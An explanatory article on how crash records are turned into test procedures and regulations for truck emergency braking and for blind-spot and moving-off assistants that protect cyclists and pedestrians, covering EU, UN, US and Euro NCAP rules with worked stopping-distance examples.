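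The simulated driver responds to the warning in 80% of runs, after 1.4 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.5), and brakes at 5.7 m/s² on average (standard deviation 1.5). The braking strength comes from the GIDAS cases, while the reaction time and the 80% response rate come from other research on drivers.

Because the driver varies from run to run, Schmidt and colleagues ran each case 10,000 times with a system that only warns and 10,000 times with the full system, for 1.27 million runs per system and about 2.5 million in total. Without any system, nothing varies randomly, so they ran each case once.

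On average, emergency braking started 20 m from the vehicle ahead and 1.8 seconds before the collision would have happened. The warning alone prevented about 23% of the crashes, though Schmidt and colleagues caution that this number depends heavily on the assumptions about the driver. The full system prevented up to 84%, and in the remaining crashes the truck hit the other vehicle at 43 km/h on average, compared with 52 km/h for the warning alone. A radar with unlimited range made practically no difference, since 200 m is enough at truck speeds.

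### What the old minimum guaranteed

European trucks did not have to be nearly as good as the simulated system. EU Regulation 347/2012 made emergency braking compulsory for new trucks in two steps, in November 2015 and November 2018. It dealt with two situations:

- **Vehicle ahead moving at a constant speed.** The truck had to avoid the collision if that vehicle was travelling at more than 32 km/h (first step) or 12 km/h (second step).
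- **Vehicle ahead standing.** The truck had to lose at least 10 km/h (first step) or 20 km/h (second step) before the impact. A truck approaching the end of a traffic jam at 80 km/h could pass the test and still hit the last car at 60 km/h.

The regulation required no performance at all against a vehicle that brakes.

Schmidt and colleagues used their case shares to estimate how many of the crashes these requirements should prevent. In 7% of the cases, the vehicle ahead was moving steadily at more than 12 km/h, so any truck that meets the second step should avoid at least those crashes. For the first step, the figure was 3%.

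To find an upper limit, they assumed that a minimum system does no better than the high-performance one against a braking vehicle, and the high-performance system avoided two-thirds of those collisions:

7% + (⅔ × 49%) ≈ 40%

The high-performance system also avoids every collision with a standing vehicle or one moving steadily:

41% + 10% + (⅔ × 49%) ≈ 84%

Applied to the 2,300 crashes a year, 84% gives the 1,900 avoided crashes that the paper reports.

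The 40% limit is loose because it assumes that the minimum system prevents no collisions with standing vehicles. In fact, a truck approaching at less than 20 km/h stops in time if its speed is cut by 20 km/h. The minimum system must also warn the driver, and in the same study the warning alone prevented 23% of crashes. The 7% lower limit is very cautious for the same reasons.

The 84% rests on favourable assumptions. The system avoids every standing vehicle largely because it is assumed to start braking at exactly the distance it needs. In practice, it must first recognise the vehicle reliably, which Schmidt and colleagues name as a key challenge, and the driver must not override it. Bosch also has a commercial interest in showing that better systems are worth having. These caveats have little effect on the comparison between the two rules. A system that only just met the law was allowed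 to fail in most situations where trucks run into other vehicles, which helps explain why early studies of German motorways found no drop in such crashes.

### Why a braking vehicle is the hard case

When the vehicle ahead is standing, the distance the truck needs depends only on its own speed and brakes. When the vehicle ahead is braking, the distance also depends on what that vehicle does next. If both come to a stop, the truck needs a gap of at least

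v_T² / 2a_T − v_L² / 2a_L

where v_T and a_T are the truck's speed and deceleration, and v_L and a_L those of the vehicle ahead.

Suppose a truck travelling at 80 km/h is behind a car that has already slowed to 60 km/h. If the car stays at 60 km/h and the truck can brake at 8 m/s², the truck needs a gap of only about 1.9 m to match the car's speed without hitting it, ignoring all delays. If the car keeps braking at 6 m/s² until it stops, the truck needs 30.9 − 23.1 ≈ 7.7 m, four times as much, because it loses speed only 2 m/s² faster than the car. A system that aims for the car's present speed will then start braking too late.

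There is also less time. Suppose a truck is following 12 m behind a car, both travelling at 50 km/h, when the car brakes at 6 m/s². At that moment the gap has not begun to shrink, so a system that reacts to the time remaining before a collision does not respond. The car needs 16 m to stop and the truck, braking at 8 m/s², needs 12 m. The truck can therefore travel another 16 m before it has to brake at full strength. This takes about 1.2 seconds, which is too short for a 1.4-second warning phase.

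The driver sets the initial gap to the vehicle ahead, and emergency braking cannot restore distance lost by following too closely. Even the high-performance system in the Bosch study failed to avoid a third of the crashes in which the vehicle ahead was braking. By the study's figures, these failures account for all of the 16% of crashes the system could not avoid.

### From the old minimum to the current UN rule

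UN Regulation 131 is the international rule for emergency braking in heavy vehicles. Its older version, published on EUR-Lex, describes the target as an ordinary mass-produced saloon car or a soft object that looks like one to the sensors. A moving target drives at a constant speed in the centre of the truck's lane. Such a test cannot include a car that is braking or standing half on the hard shoulder.

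A rule can require the system to intervene only after the driver's last chance to avoid the collision, presumably because earlier braking would interfere with drivers who still have the situation under control. According to Seiniger (2021), in *Emergency Brake Assistance for Heavy Vehicles*, that last chance comes about one second before impact in a car but about two seconds before in a truck.

Those two seconds put a ceiling on the speed a truck can lose. If a truck starts braking T seconds before it would hit a standing vehicle, and the brakes take an effective t seconds to respond, it stops in time only if its speed is no more than

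v = 2a(T − t)

With Bosch's values for emergency braking (a deceleration of 8 m/s² and an effective delay of about 0.55 seconds), the limit is about 84 km/h. If the truck manages only 6 m/s², because the road is wet or the brakes are weaker, the limit falls to about 67 km/h, which is slower than trucks travel on a motorway. The old requirement of 20 km/h was far below both values, and in Seiniger's 2021 tests, a truck with standard equipment performed much better than the regulation required.

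A UN working group began revising the rule in November 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 131*, an online list of the regulation's working papers, shows that one of the group's first documents was BASt's analysis of German heavy-vehicle crashes in 2015. The revision also aimed to bring the requirements up to the state of the art. At a meeting in January 2022, the Czech expert welcomed the proposal as good for road safety but disputed that it matched what trucks in general could do, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Although crash records show how much braking would help, the level a rule sets depends on what manufacturers can build.

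The revised version, the 02 series of amendments, entered into force on 4 January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131*. The German Federal Ministry of Transport says the two main changes are that a truck about to hit a standing vehicle must now greatly reduce its speed, and that its system must recognise pedestrians as well as vehicles, which extends truck emergency braking to towns for the first time. Under UN law, the new requirements have applied to new vehicle types since September 2025 and will apply to all new vehicles from September 2028. The EU has to convert them into its own law. Britain proposed further changes to the 02 series in November 2025.

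### The American proposal

*Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) is a joint proposal by the US road safety and truck safety regulators, NHTSA and FMCSA. It covers vehicles above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

It starts from police-based data. In an average year between 2017 and 2019, heavy vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead in around 60,000 crashes, 11% of all heavy-vehicle crashes, and 388 people died in them. Half of these crashes involved vehicles of no more than 26,000 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes), which the Bosch and AEROFLEX studies would have left out almost entirely. Most of the crashes happen at low speed and most of the deaths at high speed, so the agencies want the brakes to work at both.

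The proposed system must warn the driver and, when a collision is imminent, brake by itself at any forward speed above 10 km/h. In three track tests, the truck approaches a lead vehicle that is stopped, moving more slowly, or braking. To pass each test, the truck must not touch the lead vehicle. The European minimum of 2018 allowed an impact at 60 km/h and had no test with a braking lead vehicle.

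Two further tests check that the truck does not brake unnecessarily. In one, it drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches at roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. Crash files help little in choosing such tests, because a truck that brakes for a steel plate normally causes no crash. The agencies acknowledge that two tests cannot cover everything that might cause a false alarm.

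NHTSA adapted its existing car tests to allow for the longer stopping distances of heavy vehicles. The early truck systems it tested did not brake for a stopped vehicle. Later ones did much better, but a 2021 Freightliner Cascadia, a heavy tractor unit, gave an odd result. It avoided the lead vehicle at speeds between 40 and 85 km/h but hit it at lower speeds, after slowing considerably.

The low speeds should have been physically easier, because a truck needs far less room to stop from 30 km/h than from 80 km/h. NHTSA and FMCSA suggest that the result may depend on how manufacturers program their systems, and conclude that a truck's performance at low speed does not reliably predict its performance at high speed. Good performance at high speed does not guarantee good performance at low speed either, which matters just as much when choosing test speeds from crash data. This truck would have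 passed a single test at the speed where most people die, but most rear-end crashes by heavy vehicles in the United States happen at speeds closer to those where it failed.

The US rule on automatic braking for trucks is still unfinished. A law of November 2021 gave regulators two years to issue a standard. They published a proposal in July 2023 and took comments until September. *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*, in Safety+Health, reports that the federal agenda of 3 July 2026 listed a supplemental proposal with a target date of July. Agencies issue a supplemental proposal when they have changed the original substantially or a lot of time has passed. The agenda describes the revised text as one to "require and/or standardize equipment performance", which leaves open how much of the original requirement will survive. In late 2026 the United States still has no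 automatic braking test that new trucks must pass. The rule for cars is final, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving its deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### Euro NCAP's grid of 56 tests

Euro NCAP, the European body that publishes safety ratings for consumers, now also rates trucks. A poor rating doesn't bar a truck from the road, so Euro NCAP's tests can be stricter than the law requires. Its *Collision Avoidance Frontal Collisions Truck-to-Vehicle Test Protocol* (2025) sets out the rear-end tests.

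| Vehicle ahead | Truck speed | Impact position | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 10 to 90 km/h in steps of 10 | 0%, 50%, 100% | 27 |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 30 to 90 km/h in steps of 10 | 0%, 50%, 100% | 21 |
| Same speed as the truck, then braking at 2 or 6 m/s² | 50 km/h with a gap of 12 or 40 m; 80 km/h with a gap of 30 or 50 m | 50% | 8 |

The impact position is where the centre of the dummy car lies across the width of the truck. At 50% the two are in line, and at 0% or 100% the centre of the car lines up with one side of the truck, so only half of the car is in the truck's path. Euro NCAP includes these offset tests because drivers who break down on a motorway without a hard shoulder pull over as far as they can. The Bosch study does not cover such cases because it kept only vehicles in line with each other.

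The eight braking tests include the example worked out above, 50 km/h with a gap of 12 m. Euro NCAP allows the dummy car up to a second to reach its full deceleration, which gives the truck about half a second more. That still leaves very little time for a system that warns for 1.4 seconds before braking.

Euro NCAP's *HGV Assessment Protocol Crash Avoidance* (2025) grades braking by impact speed. A truck approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h earns full points if it stops in time or hits the target at less than 5 km/h. It earns three-quarters of the points for an impact below 15 km/h, half below 30 km/h, a quarter below 40 km/h, and nothing at 40 km/h or more. A truck that slowed by only 20 km/h, the old European minimum, would hit the target at 30 km/h and earn a quarter of the points. If the target is moving at 20 km/h, the points depend on the closing speed at impact.

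Tests at higher speeds earn more points, and tests in line with the target count six times as much as offset tests. Euro NCAP then calculates separate scores for standing, moving and braking vehicles and weights the three equally. Of the Bosch cases, 41% involved a standing vehicle, 10% a steadily moving one and 49% a braking one. The steadily moving vehicle therefore accounts for a third of the track score but only a tenth of the crashes. The protocol gives no reason for the equal weights. If the scores were weighted by crash share, the eight braking tests would make up about half of the track score, and manufacturers would have more reason to work on braking vehicles, which are the hard case.

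Three additional tests deal with drivers who are awake but not doing enough. Testers repeat a run in which the truck avoided a stationary car. Once the truck has slowed to 75% of its starting speed, they slightly turn the wheel, press the accelerator or press the brake, with one action per run. If the truck hits the car in any of the three runs, it loses a quarter of its points for the track tests. These runs are the closest the tests come to representing the two-thirds of drivers in the Bosch cases who were braking, but not hard enough.

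Testers work upwards from the lowest speed and stop when, in two consecutive tests, the truck slows by less than 5 km/h or hits the target at more than 20 km/h. For most trucks, this avoids damaging equipment without losing useful results. Read literally, though, the rule would end the series after the 20 km/h test for a truck whose system does not activate until 30 km/h, however well it brakes at 80 km/h. The Freightliner's tests would probably not have ended this early, since it slowed considerably at low speeds.

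The remaining parameters are fixed. Trucks are half laden, to represent average use, and tractor units pull a full-length trailer. The road is dry, with a peak braking coefficient (a measure of grip) of at least 0.9, and the tests take place in daylight, with no bridge or overhead sign above the track. These conditions make results repeatable, which a rating needs, but they also make the truck perform better than it would on a wet road. In CARE, Schindler and colleagues found a dry road surface in 72% of HGV crashes, and for the heaviest trucks in Sweden the share was only 51%. Trucks need more distance to stop on a wet road, so a truck with the same system and the same two seconds to respond may hit a car that it would have missed on the test track.

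## How are collisions with cyclists and pedestrians turned into tests?

In a rear-end test, the truck and the dummy car share a lane, so they stay on a collision course even if the timing is slightly off. In a right-turn test, the truck drives straight and then along a curve, while the cyclist rides along a line beside it. They meet only with the right combination of speeds, gap between their paths, curve radius and starting positions. Investigators can reconstruct some of these values after a crash but have to assume the others.

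### What the records show about the right turn

The two codes for this conflict, 241 and 243, cover 306 collisions between cyclists and trucks or vans in Lower Saxony's police files for 2008 to 2013, which is 11% of all such collisions but 22% of the deaths. Code 241 describes a vehicle turning right across the path of a pedestrian, but some police officers also enter it for cyclists. Researchers at BASt treat those entries as mistakes and count them under 243. The true number of collisions is higher, because people do not report every minor one.

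Schindler and colleagues assigned 43 GIDAS cases to this scenario, all involving trucks of 16 tonnes or more. The median truck speed at impact was 13 km/h. The truck's and cyclist's directions of travel mostly differed by 0 to 60 degrees, with a peak at 30. In 75% of cases the cyclist hit the side of the truck within 2 m of its front, and only four contact points were more than 5 m back. The typical crash therefore happens early in the turn, as the cab cuts across the cycle path.

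Malczyk and Bende (2017), in *Crashes between Heavy Vehicles and Bicyclists*, examined 62 crashes from German insurers' files involving trucks of just under 12 tonnes or more. In 35 of them (56%), the truck was turning right and the cyclist riding alongside meant to go straight on. Of the 58 drivers for whom it was known whether they braked, 51 did not brake before the collision, and six of the seven who did were driving straight ahead. Several drivers noticed something was wrong only when they heard the bicycle dragging along the road or bystanders signalled to them. The truck's wheels ran over 33 of the 62 cyclists.

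In the GIDAS cases that Johannsen and colleagues analysed, goods vehicles ran over 19 cyclists, 12 of them in crashes with code 243. A truck can run over and kill a cyclist even at 10 km/h, so impact speed, on which Euro NCAP bases its rear-end scores, is a poor measure of success in a turning test. Success depends on whether the truck stops before it crosses the cyclist's line.

### From 640 crashes to five parameters

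The German transport ministry asked BASt to develop a test procedure for turning assistants, which the ministry wanted to propose to the United Nations. *Abbiege-Assistenzsystem für Lkw* (Schreck and Seiniger, 2015) describes the work, from the national crash totals to eight track tests.

The first step was to estimate the size of the problem. Only four German states had recorded the three-digit accident type almost completely for 2008 to 2012. In those states, 57 cyclists died in urban turning crashes with goods vehicles, 86% of them in crashes coded 232 or 243, in which a vehicle turns right across a cyclist going straight on in the same direction. The national estimate for 2012 was about 640 injury crashes, with 23 cyclists killed and 118 seriously injured. These crashes accounted for only 1% of all cyclist crashes but about 6% of the 406 cyclist deaths that year. According to BASt's *"Blind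 spot" accidents*, vehicles above 7.5 tonnes were involved in 90% of the deaths.

Comparable crashes with pedestrians were much rarer, at about 55 a year with four deaths. Schreck and Seiniger therefore left pedestrians out, and the turning test that was developed from their work uses only a cyclist.

They then reviewed individual crashes, using aerial photographs to examine the junctions in 41 suitable right-turn crashes from the insurers' database. Of these crashes, 37 happened in daylight and 37 in dry conditions. They could judge visibility in 33 cases, and something might have blocked the view between truck and cyclist in only four. Another 79 crashes, with code 243, came from GIDAS. The truck's initial speed was below 30 km/h in 90% of these, and the cyclist's was below 20 km/h in 85%. The cyclist was faster than the truck in about 40%.

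Other sources disagreed with parts of this picture:

- **Stopping before the turn.** In the insurers' cases, 22% of trucks had stopped before turning. In two sets of cases from DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, the shares were about 50% and 88%. Schreck and Seiniger concluded that a test procedure should also cover trucks that start from a standstill, but none of their eight tests does.
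- **Blocked views.** Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin visited 343 junction arms with a record of such crashes and found something that could block the view at 43% of them. In GIDAS, the share was only 9% for heavy trucks. Schreck and Seiniger left obstructions out of the first version of the tests.
- **Cyclist speeds.** Schindler and colleagues considered the GIDAS speeds for cyclists too unreliable to report. Schreck and Seiniger accepted that reconstructed speeds are inexact but considered them good enough for setting the limits of a range.

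Their review produced five parameters.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Truck speed | 10 to 30 km/h | GIDAS reconstructions |
| Cyclist speed | 10 to 20 km/h | GIDAS reconstructions |
| Gap between the truck's side and the cyclist's line | 1.5 to 4.5 m | Passing distance that German courts accept; position of cycle paths |
| Radius of the turn | 5, 10 or 25 m | Usual street layouts |
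| Point of impact on the truck | 0 to 6 m behind the front corner | Insurers' and DEKRA cases; 6 m is the length of a tractor unit |

Only some of these ranges come from crash records. The databases do not contain the turn radius, and even a survey of the junction would not show the curve the driver took. Schreck and Seiniger chose the three radii pragmatically, with 25 m representing junctions where a traffic island separates the right-turn lane.

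The tests exclude some combinations of speed and curve radius because a truck with a high load may tip over if its lateral acceleration exceeds about 3 m/s². Lateral acceleration is v²/R, so the limit is about 14 km/h on a 5 m radius and 20 km/h on a 10 m radius. A truck can turn at 30 km/h only on the widest of the three curves.

### Where the cyclist is when the driver needs to know

Schreck and Seiniger's model treats the truck's front right corner as a point that moves straight ahead and then along an arc. The cyclist moves along a straight line parallel to the truck's original direction. The driver avoids the crash by stopping before the corner crosses the cyclist's line. The latest moment for telling the driver, measured in seconds before the corner would reach that line, is

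t = t_r + v / 2a

where t_r is the driver's reaction time, v the truck's speed and a its deceleration. They assumed 1.4 seconds and 6 m/s².

In the first test, the truck travels at 10 km/h (2.78 m/s) and the cyclist at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s). Their paths are 1.5 m apart, the truck's turning radius is 5 m, and the cyclist would hit the truck 6 m behind its front corner.

1. The driver needs the information 1.4 + 2.78/12 ≈ 1.63 seconds before the corner reaches the cyclist's line.
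2. At that moment, the corner still has 4.5 m to travel. The arc from the start of the turn to the cyclist's line is only 4.0 m long, so the truck is still driving straight.
3. The cyclist hits the truck 6 m behind the corner. The truck needs another 2.16 seconds to cover those 6 m, so the collision is 3.79 seconds away and the cyclist has 21.1 m to go.
4. Measured along the road, the truck's corner is 4.1 m short of the crossing point. The cyclist is therefore about 17 m behind the front of the truck.

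A full-length articulated lorry in Europe is 16.5 m long, and its driver would need to know about a cyclist level with the back of the trailer before starting to turn the wheel.

Schreck and Seiniger ran this calculation for the possible combinations of parameters, each time following the cyclist for four seconds up to the latest information point. In the example, the cyclist starts 28 m behind the truck's front. Their computer model also includes the angle of the truck's body in the curve, which the simple calculation above ignores. Together, the cyclist's positions form the zone that a sensor has to cover. This zone has a narrow strip ahead of the truck, for cases where the truck is faster than the cyclist, and a longer area behind the front corner, for cases where the cyclist is faster. The rear area bulges outwards because in some combinations the truck has already begun to turn.

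The eight tests cover this zone.

| Test | Truck (km/h) | Cyclist (km/h) | Radius (m) | Gap (m) | Impact point (m) | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 6 | Behind the front corner |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 6 | Behind the front corner |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | Behind the front corner |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | Behind the front corner |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | Beside the cab |
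| 6 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 4.5 | 0 | Ahead |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 1.5 | 6 | Ahead |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Ahead |

Schreck and Seiniger looked for the smallest set of tests that would fill the zone, rather than for the most frequent or most harmful crashes, and deliberately ignored how often each situation occurs. Their map of the zone counts combinations of parameters, not crashes. In three of the eight tests, the assumed impact point is 6 m behind the front corner, although such impacts are rare in GIDAS. These tests are useful because they need a longer sensor range. When the cyclist is twice as fast as the truck, each extra metre between the corner and the impact point puts the cyclist 2 m further back when the information is due.

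Tests of real products support testing at several relative speeds. *Required Field of View of a Sensor* (2024), a study from Graz University of Technology, summarises ADAC's tests of nine retrofit turning assistants, four of which failed. Some detected cyclists overtaking the truck but missed those riding level with it or being overtaken by it, a fault that a single test with a fast cyclist would not have revealed.

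### Why the driver gets a signal and the truck does not brake

For turning assistants, BASt chose an early, unobtrusive signal to the driver over a loud warning or automatic braking. The worked example shows why the loud warning was unattractive.

A loud warning should sound only when a crash is likely, because drivers tend to ignore or switch off warnings that are often unnecessary. A crash with a cyclist beside the truck is unlikely while the truck is driving straight. In the example, the truck begins to turn 1.43 seconds before its corner reaches the cyclist's line. If the warning sounds then, the driver takes 1.4 seconds to react, and the truck stops about half a metre past the line.

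Automatic braking would be quick enough, since a truck travelling at 10 km/h needs only 0.64 m to stop at 6 m/s², plus the distance it covers while the brakes respond. But Schreck and Seiniger advised against it for the time being because there was little experience with turning assistants and the truck might brake for no reason.

That left an early signal, mild enough for drivers to tolerate. According to BASt, the system in effect signals every cyclist who passes the truck or is passed by it. The weakest point of the derivation is its assumption that the driver then reacts within 1.4 seconds. Schreck and Seiniger excluded the form of the signal from their work, so they had no measurements of how drivers respond to it. A driver who sees the same lamp light up dozens of times a day may well take longer to react, or not react at all.

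BASt also changed its assumptions over time, from 1.4 seconds and 6 m/s² to 1.4 seconds and 5 m/s², and one summary uses 1.2 seconds and 5 m/s². With the last pair, the cyclist in the example is 16.5 m behind the truck's front instead of 16.9 m. The exact choice therefore hardly affects the sensor zone, but the number of crashes avoided depends heavily on how drivers actually behave.

The case against automatic braking has weakened as the technology has improved. GlobalAutoRegs' *Blind Spot Information System for the Detection of Bicycles* lists a later UN working document that calls for automatic braking as the next step. It describes a truck at about 15 km/h that brakes after it starts turning, once the system has detected the bicycle with high confidence.

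### From the draft to UN Regulation 151

Before the tests could become a rule, BASt had to find out whether they could be carried out in practice. *A Draft Regulation for Driver Assist Systems addressing Truck-Cyclist Blind Spot Accidents*, by Seiniger, Gail and Schreck, reports trials with a tractor unit alone, a tractor with a semi-trailer, and a rigid truck. A belt pulled the bicycle dummy along its line, synchronised with the truck's movement.

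On the same corner, a tractor alone turned much like a car, while the driver of the articulated lorry first steered left to keep the trailer off the inside kerb. An exact path for all trucks was impractical, so BASt marked out a corridor with cones instead. Four seconds of approach was too short for some tests, so the draft allowed eight. Test drivers leave the indicator off because drivers in real crashes may not have used it.

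The refined set had seven tests, and the truck's top speed had fallen from 30 to 20 km/h. The draft that Germany submitted for a UN meeting in April 2017 had twelve tests because it repeated five of the seven with a narrower corridor, which leaves the driver less room to swing out before the turn.

The UN's working party on general safety amended the draft and sent it to the world forum for vehicle rules for its March 2019 meeting. UN Regulation 151 entered into force on 15 November 2019. In the EU, it has applied to new types of truck above 3.5 tonnes since July 2022 and to all new trucks above that weight since July 2024, according to *Influence of Blind Spot Assistance Systems in Heavy Commercial Vehicles* (2023), which also describes the tests in the adopted version.

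| Test | Truck | Bicycle | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist crossing in front | Standing | 5 km/h from the right, 1.15 m ahead of the truck | Signal at least 2 m before the bicycle reaches the truck's right front corner |
| Cyclist coming up alongside | Standing | 20 km/h, 2.75 m to the side | Signal by the time the bicycle is 7.77 m behind the truck's front |
| Both moving | 10 or 20 km/h | 10 or 20 km/h, 1.25 or 4.25 m to the side | Signal by a point that depends on the speeds |
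| False alarm | Moving | None, or a stationary bicycle | No signal for a traffic sign or the stationary bicycle |

The distances in the standing tests are based on BASt's reaction time of 1.4 seconds, in which a cyclist covers 7.78 m at 20 km/h and 1.94 m at 5 km/h. The calculation has no braking term because the truck is already stationary and the driver only has to keep it there. These tests also fill the gap shown by the DEKRA cases.

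The rule requires the system to work at truck speeds up to 30 km/h and to detect cyclists riding at 5 to 20 km/h. The detection area runs from 7 m ahead of the truck's right front corner to 30 m behind it, and from 0.9 to 4.25 m to the side. The cyclist in the worked example, who starts 28 m back, is just inside this area. Germany's 2018 criteria for retrofitted systems specified a zone only 6 m long, measured from the front of the truck, and a system with no more range than that would detect this cyclist too late.

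The rule also requires a signal when the gap to the truck is between 0.25 and 0.9 m. CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, had proposed raising the lower limit to 0.5 m to avoid too many false warnings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *BSIS* (2018). The adopted text kept 0.25 m.

The signal is due before the system can determine how tightly the truck will turn or where the bicycle would hit it. Some test cases are therefore identical to the sensor, according to the Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Draft AIS-186/D1* (2022), an Indian standard based on the UN rule. These cases put the bicycle and the truck in the same relative positions and differ only in the assumed turning radius and impact point, so the test table has more rows than the system has different situations to detect.

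A manufacturer could also tune a system to the listed combinations. To prevent this, the UN text lets the testing body choose others within the permitted speeds and gaps, provided they would lead to a collision. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 105/00* (2023), which otherwise reproduces the UN rule, omits this wording.

The UN tests do not include parked cars between the truck and the cyclist. *Influence of Blind Spot Assistance Systems in Heavy Commercial Vehicles* reports trials in Ingolstadt that did, with a bicycle passing a standing truck behind a row of parked vehicles. The paper found that obstacles, the lateral gap and the difference in speed can all strongly affect how reliably a system detects the cyclist. Ultrasonic and radar sensors usually sit at the height of the truck's frame, where a parked car blocks them, but a camera at the top of the cab can see over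 it. If the Berlin researchers are right that nearly half of the problem junctions have some obstruction, a system could pass every UN test and still fail at many of those junctions.

### Rebuilding real turns

BASt's model uses idealised paths, whereas Johannsen and colleagues rebuilt five real crashes in PC-Crash because the pre-crash matrix excluded turning trucks. The exclusion was due to the program that generated the movements, since the file format could already describe a turning truck without a trailer. The format lacked the fields needed for trailers, so they proposed adding the trailer's dimensions, the number and position of its axles, and the point where it joins the truck.

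The researchers took the five crashes from the 2013 Hannover cases and tried to include different kinds of vehicle, but only one crash with an articulated lorry had enough data. The woman hit by that lorry died, and the other cyclists had only minor injuries. In the two crashes not described earlier, a small truck and a larger one without a trailer hit cyclists riding on paths about 2 m from the road. The driver of the larger truck should have been able to see the cyclist in the wide-angle mirror the whole time. The small truck was not required to have such a mirror, which would have shown the cyclist only at its outer edge.

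For the larger truck, they also moved the cycle path right up to the road in the simulation, which made the cyclist easier to see. But in BASt's model, a path next to the road also gives the driver less time to react. A truck turning at 10 km/h with a 5 m radius reaches a cyclist 4.5 m away about 2.6 seconds after it begins to turn, but reaches a cyclist 1.5 m away after only 1.4 seconds.

Johannsen and colleagues simulated one version of each crash. They recommend simulating several, because the speeds before impact are uncertain and a slightly different approach speed could put a cyclist in or out of a mirror's view. Even with the current version of the matrix, anyone replaying a turning articulated lorry needs to check that the file describes the trailer separately, because the trailer's wheels follow a tighter curve than the cab.

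The Graz study used the same program to reconstruct 38 Austrian crashes between trucks and cyclists and find how far a sensor would have to see for the truck to stop in time. For right turns, a warning system needed to see about 17.5 m to the rear, close to the 17 m in the worked example, and about 10 m to the side, more than twice the 4.25 m in the UN rule. The Graz trucks follow reconstructed paths, which may include steering left before the turn, and as the cab turns, a cyclist behind it ends up further to the side of the sensor. The researchers assumed that drivers react in 0.8 seconds, faster than BASt assumed, and slower drivers would need an even earlier warning.

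### Two kinds of pedestrian crash

Schindler and colleagues found two quite different groups among the 34 GIDAS crashes with crossing pedestrians, which the accident type does not separate. In 16 crashes, the truck ran over the pedestrian, usually at less than 10 km/h. In ten of these, the truck had been standing, for example at a traffic light, and pulled away as someone crossed directly in front of it. In the other 18 crashes, the truck struck the pedestrian but did not run over them. The average impact speed was 23 km/h, and a quarter of these trucks were going faster than 40 km/h. They had hardly slowed down before the impact, so many of the drivers probably braked late or not at all.

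If the trucks that ran over pedestrians were moving at about 5 km/h, the average speed over all 34 crashes is about 15 km/h. A test at 15 km/h would represent almost none of these crashes and would miss what makes each kind difficult.

When a truck pulls away and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian is so close to the front that the cab may hide them from the driver. If the pedestrian is 1 m ahead and the truck accelerates at 1 m/s², the truck covers that metre in 1.4 seconds, which is the reaction time BASt assumed. The driver therefore needs to know about the pedestrian before setting off, and braking performance hardly matters. A suitable test has to check whether the sensor can detect a person within the first metre or two in front of a stationary truck.

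At 23 km/h, the driver would need the information 1.9 seconds before the impact, by the same formula as for the right turn, when the truck is 12 m away. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is then still 2.7 m short of the point of impact and may not have left the pavement. A system that alerted the driver to everyone in that position would do so constantly in a town. Automatic braking can start later, because the truck needs only about 0.5 seconds of full braking plus the brake delay. The test for this situation has to measure how late the system can recognise a person stepping out and still stop the truck.

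The UN rules divide the problem in the same way. UN Regulation 159 deals with collisions when a truck moves off from rest. Its tests cover trucks that are stationary, pulling away or driving straight ahead at no more than 10 km/h. It has been in force since 10 June 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 159*. The regulation covers the ten crashes in which the truck had been standing. Most of the 18 impacts at higher speed fall instead under the revised UN Regulation 131, which requires emergency braking systems to recognise pedestrians.

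A July 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R159* (2026), would allow the moving-off system to be approved as a separate component as well as part of a complete truck. Euro NCAP's truck rating separates low-speed manoeuvres from frontal collisions, so it can show that a truck brakes well for a pedestrian in the road but is poor at detecting one in front of its bumper.

Neither UN regulation quite fits crashes in which a turning truck hits a pedestrian. GIDAS contains ten such crashes on pavements, nearly a fifth of all those with pedestrians. Regulation 159 covers trucks driving straight ahead, and Regulation 151 uses a bicycle as the test target. A sensor that can detect bicycles may well detect pedestrians too, but the approval tests do not check this.

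### Professional drivers on a test track

None of these derivations includes measurements of what truck drivers do when they notice a cyclist or pedestrian in time. Schindler and Bianchi Piccinini (2021) tried to measure this in *Truck drivers’ behavior in encounters with vulnerable road users at intersections*. Thirteen people who regularly drive trucks took an articulated lorry around a track near Gothenburg. The researchers told them the study was testing a new steering support system. Each driver completed a training lap, two laps without dummies, one with a cyclist dummy, one with a pedestrian dummy and a final lap without dummies. About half the drivers met the cyclist first, and the rest met the pedestrian first.

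In the cyclist lap, a dummy rode at 15 km/h on a cycle path beside the road. The truck overtook the dummy about 20 m before the junction, where the driver was to turn right. Usable speed data exist for 11 drivers.

| | Without the cyclist | With the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the crossing point when braking began | 41 m | 42 m |
| Speed when braking began | 25 km/h | 24 km/h |
| Lowest speed | 8.0 km/h | 3.3 km/h |
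| Distance from the crossing point at the lowest speed | 1.3 m | 9.3 m |

The drivers would have braked for the corner anyway, but the cyclist made them brake harder and stop, or nearly stop, earlier. The difference became visible about 30 m before the crossing point. The drivers also looked more often towards the front right and the right.

For a truck at 24 km/h, the formula puts BASt's latest information point about 2 seconds, or 13 m, before the crossing point. By then, a driver who has seen the cyclist is already going noticeably more slowly than one who has not. Schindler and Bianchi Piccinini suggest that a system could therefore stay silent when the driver is slowing down and warn one who keeps to the usual speed. This might solve the problem of the lamp lighting up for every cyclist. However, both drivers brake, so the system would have to tell them apart by rather small differences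 in speed, and the study has data from only 11 drivers at one junction for setting the threshold.

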